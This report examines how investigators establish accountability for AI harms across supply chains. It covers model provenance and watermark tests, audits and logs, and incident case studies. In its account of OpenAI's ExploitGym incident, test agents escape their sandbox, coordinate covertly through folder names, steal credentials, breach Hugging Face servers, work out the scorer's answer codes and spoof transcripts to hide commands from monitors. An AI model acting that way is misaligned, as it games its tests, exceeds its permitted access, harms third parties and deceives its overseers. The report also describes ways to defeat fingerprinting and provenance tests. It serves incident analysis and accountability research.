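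Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, avoids much of this by using multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000, choosing ones that the source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. The reasoning is similar to a teacher's when two students hand in the same strange mistakes. Stemma then asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders and counts the answers that match the source model's. Selecting the questions requires the source model's probabilities for each option, but testing the suspect model requires only its text output.

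Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. It found 93.5 percent in a second experiment, in which the researchers varied system prompts, search tools and other settings. A pharmacy chain that adds its own instructions to the model therefore wouldn't necessarily hide the model's origin. But the researchers didn't test a company that deliberately changes its answers to the questions, and they warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

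A false positive rate of 1 percent can be too high for a broad search. If 10 of 1,000 models on a website derive from the developer's model, Stemma would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Stemma is much better suited to a dispute like the pharmacy's, where other evidence already points to one model.

### Comparing weights

An expert who can read both sets of weights can do much better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are independent, which is true if the two training runs started from separately drawn random numbers, even if they used the same data.

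Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose order doesn't affect the model's answers. The random starting numbers determine each unit's position, and fine-tuning normally doesn't change it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an origin, units in the same position tend to pair up. If they don't, every arrangement of pairs is equally likely, so the tester can calculate an exact p-value for each layer and combine the results.

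Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, and between 0.16 and 0.88 for the four unrelated pairs they report in detail. They don't prescribe a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 will wrongly flag 5 percent of unrelated pairs. A tester can reduce these errors by choosing one in a million instead, and still detect the related pairs because their p-values are far lower.

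The relationship also remains detectable after heavy retraining. The test linked the mathematics model Llemma to Meta's Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. A modification of that size would probably pass the AI Act's one-third threshold and make the modifier a provider, but the modified model would still be traceable to the original developer's model through its weights.

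A fine-tuner that wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the hidden units after training, which defeats the exact test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two pairings of the units, since a shuffle changes both in the same way. This test does not give exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated models, and it can identify individual layers copied from one model into another.

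Bin Adil and Aamir turned several published methods into a tool that anyone can run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of all 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 known base models. It reports a match only when the estimated probability is at least 90 percent, and labels the evidence inconclusive between 50 and 90 percent. In their benchmark, it identified the correct parent of all 13 derived models and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. With that many pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

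They set the threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The correlation was hard to interpret until people knew that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

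The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merged model, a model made by blending the weights of several others. For one merged model with published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, it estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. It needs a list of possible source models, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. The shares describe the weights, so they don't show that a source model making up 37 percent of the merged model contributed 37 percent of a wrong dose.

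Methods that compare weights cannot detect distillation, in which a company trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. If the fine-tuner had distilled the developer's model, the new model could have learned the dosing error without using any of the developer's weights.

Most of these tests don't show which model came first. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) lists this as a limit of its weight-based score, which also can't prove ownership. Two companies' fine-tuned versions of the same base model will look related even if neither company took anything from the other.

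In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to use training data to infer which of two models was derived from the other. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and any model derived from it inherits part of that increase. Suppose model A was fine-tuned on pharmacists' conversations. If model B fits those conversations as well as A does, and also fits a set of insurance letters that A never saw, B probably came from A.

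Their method applies this comparison to every pair of models and finds the family tree that fits best overall. It identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples, compared with about 17 percent for guessing in most of their tests. The tester has to know every kind of data used for fine-tuning, have every model in the tree, and obtain the probability that each model assigns to a chosen text. An outside investigator will rarely have all of this, but the fine-tuner's customer might.

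### Fingerprints and watermarks

The tests above detect an intrinsic fingerprint, a pattern that ordinary training leaves behind. A developer can also embed a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. A watermark marks the text instead of the model. The model slightly favours certain words, so somebody who knows the pattern can recognise a long enough passage without querying the model.

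Both kinds of mark are useful in the pharmacy case only if they survive the fine-tuner's training, and older embedded fingerprints often don't. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on three harmless datasets and found that Chain&Hash fingerprints disappeared completely, while those from another method were unreliable. *EverTracer* (2025) likewise reports success rates close to 0 percent for one method and a drop to 0 percent on some Llama models for another.

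Newer designs do better in their designers' tests. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. *R-CoT* (2026) puts its mark in the model's written reasoning, and detection never fell below 95 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Some of the older failures became known only when the designers of competing methods ran the tests, so the newer results need independent checks too. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that a company can try to filter out the secret prompt or train the model to forget it.

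A host can add a watermark while its server generates each answer, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out that step. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several such watermarks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Compressing the model to use less memory barely affected them. But none survived 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text well, and the detection rate of one leading method fell from 99 to 35 percent, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

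*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) presents a more durable watermark and compares it with three others after fine-tuning the same Llama model on Alpaca, the harmless instruction set that Qi and colleagues also used. The table shows the share of watermarked passages that each method detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Watermark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
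|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| KGW Distilled | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |

All four were weaker on the kind of text the fine-tuning had targeted. This is a problem for investigators, because a harmful output will often be the kind of text the fine-tuner trained the model to write. The passages in the news tests were also 200 tokens long, while an order for a medicine may contain only ten.

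OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The developer has to keep the original weights secret, since anyone with both versions could work out the mark and remove it. So only the developer can run the test or offer it to others, even though the result may be evidence for or against that developer.

Merging can also weaken a watermark. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged a watermarked model in equal parts with its unwatermarked original, the leading method's detection rate fell to 50 percent. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses this by including resistance to merging in the training that creates the watermark.

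A developer that added no mark can still test whether another company's model, or even a text alone, is independent of its training run. Language models tend to remember material from late in their training better than material from early on, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) bases a test on this tendency. Because the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would do better on the later examples only by chance, so the test can give an exact p-value. The developer has to supply its training data, and the test needs either a large amount of text or several partly retrained models.

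### Which model answered a request

Knowing a model's family isn't enough to identify which version produced the order on the day of the injury. The simplest evidence is the model name in the log, but the host writes that name and could quietly send some requests to a smaller or compressed model to save money. Provenance tests are poorly suited to detecting this substitution because they are designed to give the same result for a model and its compressed copy, which an auditor would need to tell apart.

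*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for whether a hosted service has altered the model it offers. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests the null hypothesis that both sets of answers came from the same source. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

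A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since it can come from compression, a software error or a changed setting. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model, which they can get for downloadable models but not for those that only the developer holds. The audit covers only the service at the time of the test, so somebody who starts testing six weeks after the injury learns little about the model that placed the order, unless the chain had been saving answers to a fixed set of prompts all along.

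Cryptography can give a firmer answer if the companies set it up beforehand. To sign a model file, the developer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The pharmacy chain can recalculate the hash and check the signature to confirm that it has the file the developer signed. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the file, but not who or whether the change affected any doses. A fine-tuner can sign its own version too, which would give an investigator a dated sequence of files to compare.

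A signature on a stored file doesn't show that the server used that file. Hardware attestation can provide that evidence. A processor that supports it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip by the manufacturer. If that software also checks the weights and signs each answer, the customer gets a receipt that connects the answer to a particular model. Others in the supply chain could keep these receipts even after the developer had deleted its logs.

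Attestation depends on the chip's security and on the cooperation of whoever runs the machines. It covers only what the designers included in the measurement, so attesting to the weights doesn't establish which system prompt or search results the model received. It also can't show that the model was safe.

### Which training data shaped an output

If the fine-tuner's model gets a dose wrong, the patient may want to know whether the error came from the pharmacists' conversations used to fine-tune it. One way to investigate is to search the training data for text that matches the output. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its several trillion tokens of training data. This works only because the institute publishes that data. For most commercial models, the developer or the fine-tuner would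 have to run the search.

An influence estimate addresses the causal question more directly. It approximates how much the probability of an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the direction in which the weights must move to make a text more likely, and H describes how much such a move would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely. The calculation requires the weights and the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

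Influence estimates and ordinary text search can identify different training documents. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Text search was better at finding documents that stated a fact, but other documents often had the most effect on the model's answer.

A pharmacist's conversation that contains the same wrong dose is therefore only a lead. The model might have learned the dose from a hundred other documents, or misread a decimal point without having seen any bad example. An influence estimate is better evidence, but it is an approximation based on very small changes to the training data, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing a whole dataset. The expert can check it by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect conversations and running the replacement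 test.

The parties sometimes disagree about whether a company used certain data at all. A membership inference test looks for signs in a model's behavior that it was trained on particular texts. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes three ways to defeat such tests: training on only part of the data, rewriting it first, or training one model on it and using that model to train another. Existing tests failed against these tactics, wrongly suggesting that the company had not used the data. The paper proposes looking for broader patterns of wording that remain in the model's answers. Even a reliable result would show only that the fine-tuner used the conversations, not that they caused the error.

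### Which step or agent failed

Many systems divide a task among several agents. In the pharmacy, one agent might read the prescription, a second choose the product and a third send the order. If the first misreads 1.0 milligram as 10 milligrams, the others may pass the mistake along without doing anything unusual.

An investigator needs a log that records each model's input and output, each tool call with its exact arguments, the tool's reply, and the time. A shared task number connects the entries when several companies' systems take part. The log kept by the system that receives a tool call, such as an order system, is especially valuable because the agent didn't write it. A model's account of why it acted is weaker evidence than the record of what it sent. A company can make later tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous one.

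Agent identifiers show which agent made a call and whose credentials it used. As Blycha and colleagues explain, the Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how they communicate with each other. Combined with credential checks, such protocols can establish that a certain agent existed and had technical permission to act, but not who validly granted that authority or who is legally responsible for the agent. If agents share a password, the log may not show which one made the call.

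Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, built from failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs and compared their answers with the experts'.

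The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step. Some methods did worse than guessing.

West, Weng and colleagues (2025) made considerable progress on the second task in *Abduct, Act, Predict*. They instructed a model to suggest a cause, propose the smallest correction and predict whether the corrected task would have succeeded. This method identified the right step in 47.5 percent of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29.3 percent of those from human-designed systems. It resembles a replacement test, except that the model predicts the result of the rerun without carrying it out. If the tools still exist, an investigator can use the model's answer to choose which steps to actually rerun.

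The benchmark's definition also omits some decisions that matter for control, because only a step that an agent took can count as the decisive error. This excludes the pharmacy chain's decision not to require a pharmacist's approval. Someone reading the log might correctly identify the first agent's misreading as the decisive error and find no record of the approval requirement that would have caught it.

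### Error rates compared

The rates below come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A false positive is a wrong match or accusation, and a false negative is a real connection or change that the method missed.

| Method | What it identifies | Who must cooperate | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing first tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Likely parent model | Nobody, if the tester can query the models | 5–10% of positive findings | 10–20% |
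| Multiple-choice questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Related model | Holder of the source model | 1%, set by the tester | 12.2% |
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Shared origin of weights | Holders of both sets of weights | Set by the tester | 0 of 69 pairs |
| Sampling weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Likely parent; shares in a merge | Holder of the suspect weights | 0 of 107 pairs | 0 of 13 models |
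| Tracing inherited training (Ogawa and colleagues) | Direction of descent | Hosts that reveal probabilities; someone who knows the training tasks | Wrong parent in 26% of cases | Same 26% |
| Embedded fingerprint | Model that carries the mark | Developer that embedded it | Depends on the design | From under 5% to about 100% after fine-tuning |
| Watermark in the weights (Bakshi and colleagues) | Text from a marked model | Developer with the original weights | 1%, set by the tester | 0% on news-style text and 30% on answers, after fine-tuning |
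| Substitution audit (Gao and colleagues) | Service that differs from a reference model | Holder of a trusted copy | Set by the tester | About 23% for a typical alteration |
| Signature or attestation | Exact file or loaded software | Signer; for attestation, also the host and chip maker | Very rare while keys and hardware are secure | No result if nobody set it up beforehand |
| Text matching or influence estimate | Training documents that may have contributed | Holder of the training data; for influence, also of the weights | No standard rate | No standard rate |
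| Automated failure attribution (Who&When) | Agent and step that failed | Holders of the logs | Wrong agent in 46.5% of cases, wrong step in 85.8% | Same, since each wrong answer also misses the right one |

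## What investigations of incidents and supply chains have established

For most AI incidents, outsiders have little more than the company's own statement. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, is an exception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which outside researchers studied the agents' transcripts. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint adds allegations that no court has tested yet.

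OpenAI both trained and ran the models, so nobody had to divide control between a developer and a deployer. The accounts help with an earlier step, proving what a company could have changed and what it knew at the time.

### How agents in a test attacked another company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without direct internet access. It could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own systems. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and never intended to release it.

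Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them (22 percent) over many attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass, noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and began leaving messages in folder names. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

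The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its passwords. Agents then used another flaw to run commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

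OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer code for any task, but they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they hadn't earned. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built that check. If METR is right, securing the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack.

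### Which means of control OpenAI had

OpenAI chose the models, tasks and tools, ran the machines and could stop the test at any time. It also chose to run the agents without some safeguards: the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, the products' system prompts, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI says it leaves out the filters in such tests to measure a model's full ability.

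After the attack, OpenAI did something close to a replacement test by running ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this change could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1 percent of its level in the original set-up. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company has since added monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

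OpenAI reported these figures itself. The first experiment replaced both the prompt and the harness, so it can't show which change mattered. OpenAI presents the results as evidence that its customers are safer than the test environment was, but they are equally good evidence that OpenAI already had safeguards that could have prevented much of the harm.

The findings don't settle whether OpenAI was careless, because a careful company might also switch off safeguards that hide what a model can do. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's network restrictions and monitoring with those a careful company would have used, since tightening either would not have spoiled the measurement. Until early July, OpenAI gave many agents the same Artifactory credentials, and its monitoring of written reasoning had focused more on internal coding work than on research tests.

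The models' training also contributed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs for the research model, agents probed their environment for unintended tools increasingly often and were sometimes rewarded for it. The finding does not establish how much of the attack this behavior explains. To measure that, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the faulty tasks.

Other parties contributed to the attack but had less control over it than OpenAI. JFrog's software contained the flaws, ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, and users of Hugging Face had left credentials in public places. Hugging Face's own software had two weaknesses, since fixed, that let the agents run code. Removing any one of these problems might have blocked the route the agents took, though they could have found another. Hugging Face removed the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could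 shut them down.

### Warnings before and after the attack

OpenAI had several chances to use its control before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
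| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Stopped ExploitGym, and connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 |

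Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff knew about the message board on June 27 and let the test run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's existence or significance in early July. An investigator therefore needs to know both when the software raised a warning and when that warning reached someone with the authority to stop the test.

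Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it described a log of more than 17,000 events and said it didn't know which model had powered the attack. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. A developer's control over misuse can therefore deprive a victim of tools for investigating an attack.

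Linking the attack to OpenAI required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face; no provenance test made the link. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

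Shutting down the models took time, even though OpenAI held every copy. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights. But on July 29, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family.

### What California alleges and how OpenAI replies

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16, 2026. Part of the complaint matches OpenAI's admissions that it tested the models without its usual safeguards and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

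California goes further on several points:

- The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight while it broke its own internal policies.
- OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

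The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company learned of the attack. California's complaint says OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report says its own security tool raised an alert on July 19 and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported much the same version from OpenAI three months before the lawsuit. OpenAI's monitoring looks better in its own version, but in both versions the company failed to connect its agents to the attack until a week after the break-in.

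OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His response disputes the allegation of poor cooperation but is less informative about the decisions in June and July, because the steps he listed all came after the attack.

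Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants court orders, repayment of money that people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The court can decide the case without working out what share of Hugging Face's losses each contributor caused.

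### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's findings are the most independent evidence about the attack, but OpenAI set the limits of the work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as July 7 to 13. METR says it formally began on June 26, though nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later.

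METR's outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier incidents in training. METR therefore established a great deal about what the agents did and much less about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. It did not test OpenAI's explanation for letting the evaluation continue on June 27, and that explanation matters most for determining fault.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts marked in the text. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

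Investigators have another reason to check an agent's transcript against the logs of the servers it contacted: the agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale spoofing of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

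METR has since called for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were active, and examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That would be much better evidence of what the developer contributed, though METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

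### Changed instructions and a hijacked tool

Two incidents at xAI, which makes and runs the chatbot Grok, show more clearly the effect of changing the system prompt alone. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt early on May 14 without authorisation, bypassing its review of prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

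In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said a software update had added outdated instructions to the prompt, which stayed there for about 16 hours. Its engineers removed lines one at a time and tested the result. They blamed a few sentences, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

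The experiment supports only part of that claim, because Grok's training may have made it react so strongly to those sentences. xAI would have had to test the same sentences on another model to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. xAI was responsible either way, because it controlled both.

The July incident also shows that published prompts are imperfect evidence of the instructions a model received. Software often assembles those instructions from several pieces, and in this case an update added old instructions that nobody intended to use. An investigator needs the complete text that the model received with each request.

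A deployer can also lose control of its own tool to an intruder. In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Binance, they prepared for months, conducted sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal noted that the tool belonged to Binance and argued that none of the other steps needed AI. As the deployer, Binance could restrict what the tool did, whoever trained the model behind it. But narrower permissions would have prevented little of the loss if the thieves could have reached the money without the tool.

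### Whether a developer can reach a model after delivery

The best sworn evidence on a developer's control after delivery comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and officials suggested that Anthropic might tamper with its technology during a war. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response, according to Lawfare.

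Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore in a March 2026 court filing that the company can't alter or shut off Claude once the military is running it. AI News quotes the filing in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

Anthropic had an incentive to play down its power, but the government had the motive and technical knowledge to contradict it. The commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who also decided Mobley's case against Workday, repeatedly noted that the government had either not disputed Anthropic's claims or agreed with them. The commentary also interprets the government's testimony as confirming Anthropic's technical account.

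The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could in theory deliver a harmful update, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Axios reports Anthropic's answer that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Both arguments can be right, because the developer decides what goes into each new version and the customer decides whether to install it.

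A developer that can supply new versions could still be in control under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Judge Lin didn't need to measure Anthropic's control to decide the case. She later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, since it had kept negotiating for Anthropic's technology.

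### How far each company can see

OpenAI and the Pentagon are unusually well placed to find out what happened in their own systems. A company in an ordinary supply chain often knows only the firms it has contracts with. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy chain knows the fine-tuner and perhaps the name of the base model, but not how the developer prepared the training data. The developer sees the fine-tuner's account but may never learn that a pharmacy is using the fine-tuned model.

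Missing information weakens control even when a company has the technical power to act. A developer can't warn a pharmacy it has never heard of, and its only quick remedy may be to suspend the fine-tuner, which would cut off all the fine-tuner's customers. The pharmacy can see each wrong order but can't tell whether other pharmacies are getting the same error.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) studied who takes part in AI supply chains and who suffers when they fail. They argue that these chains lack the modular parts and alternative suppliers that help other industries isolate and correct faults. A carmaker can recall one batch of brakes and fit another supplier's, but a fine-tuner that swaps its base model has to repeat its training and testing, and the new model may bring errors of its own. They also stress that a company's market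 power affects which remedies it can obtain. A pharmacy chain with thousands of shops may persuade a developer to investigate, while a single pharmacy probably can't.

Information also gets lost as models pass from one company to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family relationships among almost two million models on Hugging Face. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms, and documentation became shorter and relied more on templates. For example, a fine-tuner might omit the developer's warning about dosing errors from its model card and the developer's restriction on medical use from its licence.

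Mapping relationships doesn't by itself measure control, and this map covers only public models. It would omit the most important dependency in the hosted pharmacy case, a private fine-tuned model on the developer's own servers.

### What standard contracts provide

Contracts could let each company see more of the supply chain by giving it a right to the others' records, but standard terms mostly don't. The table compares OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 with two licences for downloadable weights: Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, and Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence that OpenAI uses for gpt-oss. Companies revise their terms, and large customers often negotiate their own.

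| Subject | OpenAI's business terms | Llama 3 licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | OpenAI keeps its own for a limited period | No duty to keep or share any | No duty to keep or share any |
| Audits | Mainly of data protection | None | None |
| Suspension | OpenAI can suspend a customer for security risks or serious breaches | Meta can end the licence for a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Ends mainly if the user brings certain patent claims |
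| Indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages) | OpenAI covers some intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its own application | The user covers claims against Meta that arise from its use | None from the developer |

The GDPR's right to audit is narrow. A company that processes personal data for a customer must let that customer check how it handles the data. The pharmacy chain might learn from such an audit who could read its patients' orders, but not what the developer knew about dosing errors or how it tested the model.

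OpenAI can enforce its suspension clause by refusing requests. Meta's clause looks similar, but to enforce it Meta would first have to discover that a user had broken the licence, and then rely on the user or a court to get the model deleted.

Indemnity can move the cost away from the party with the most control. Suppose the pharmacy's developer used OpenAI's 2023 terms and the chain was its direct customer. If the patient sued the developer over the chain's ordering system, the chain might have to cover the developer's costs, even if the original training caused the wrong dose. OpenAI indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims, and excludes those that arise from a customer's fine-tuning. The terms also generally limit a claim between the companies to the fees of the previous twelve months, so a chain that had paid €20,000 could recover at most that amount towards the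 patient's €600,000.

These clauses are evidence of what the companies agreed to, and sometimes of which of them had more bargaining power. A clause that makes the chain responsible for "its application" doesn't show that the chain could have corrected a fault in the weights.

### Which incidents the public hears about

All this evidence comes from incidents that somebody chose or was forced to disclose. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced its role five days later. Millions of people could see Grok's posts. Ramasamy described Anthropic's access to classified systems because Anthropic was suing the government. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's servers, the public might have learned much less.

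California's complaint against OpenAI gives a rare indication of how many incidents go undisclosed. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed about a third at most. Both figures depend on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, and the undisclosed incidents may have been less serious than the disclosed ones.

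Disclosure rates probably also differ between kinds of company, which can distort conclusions about who causes harm. Suppose developers' tests and small deployers' products each produce 100 incidents. If the public learns of 34 incidents from developers and 5 from deployers, developers will seem responsible for 87 percent of incidents, although their true share is half. A wrong dose at one pharmacy, for example, may look like an ordinary human mistake, and nobody may think to check which model placed the order.

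Harm from downloaded weights is especially easy to miss because no host keeps a record and the user has little reason to report it. Most well-documented cases come from large companies that ran the model themselves and kept extensive logs. These cases show what an investigator can establish under good conditions, but not how often the developer, fine-tuner or deployer could have prevented the harm.

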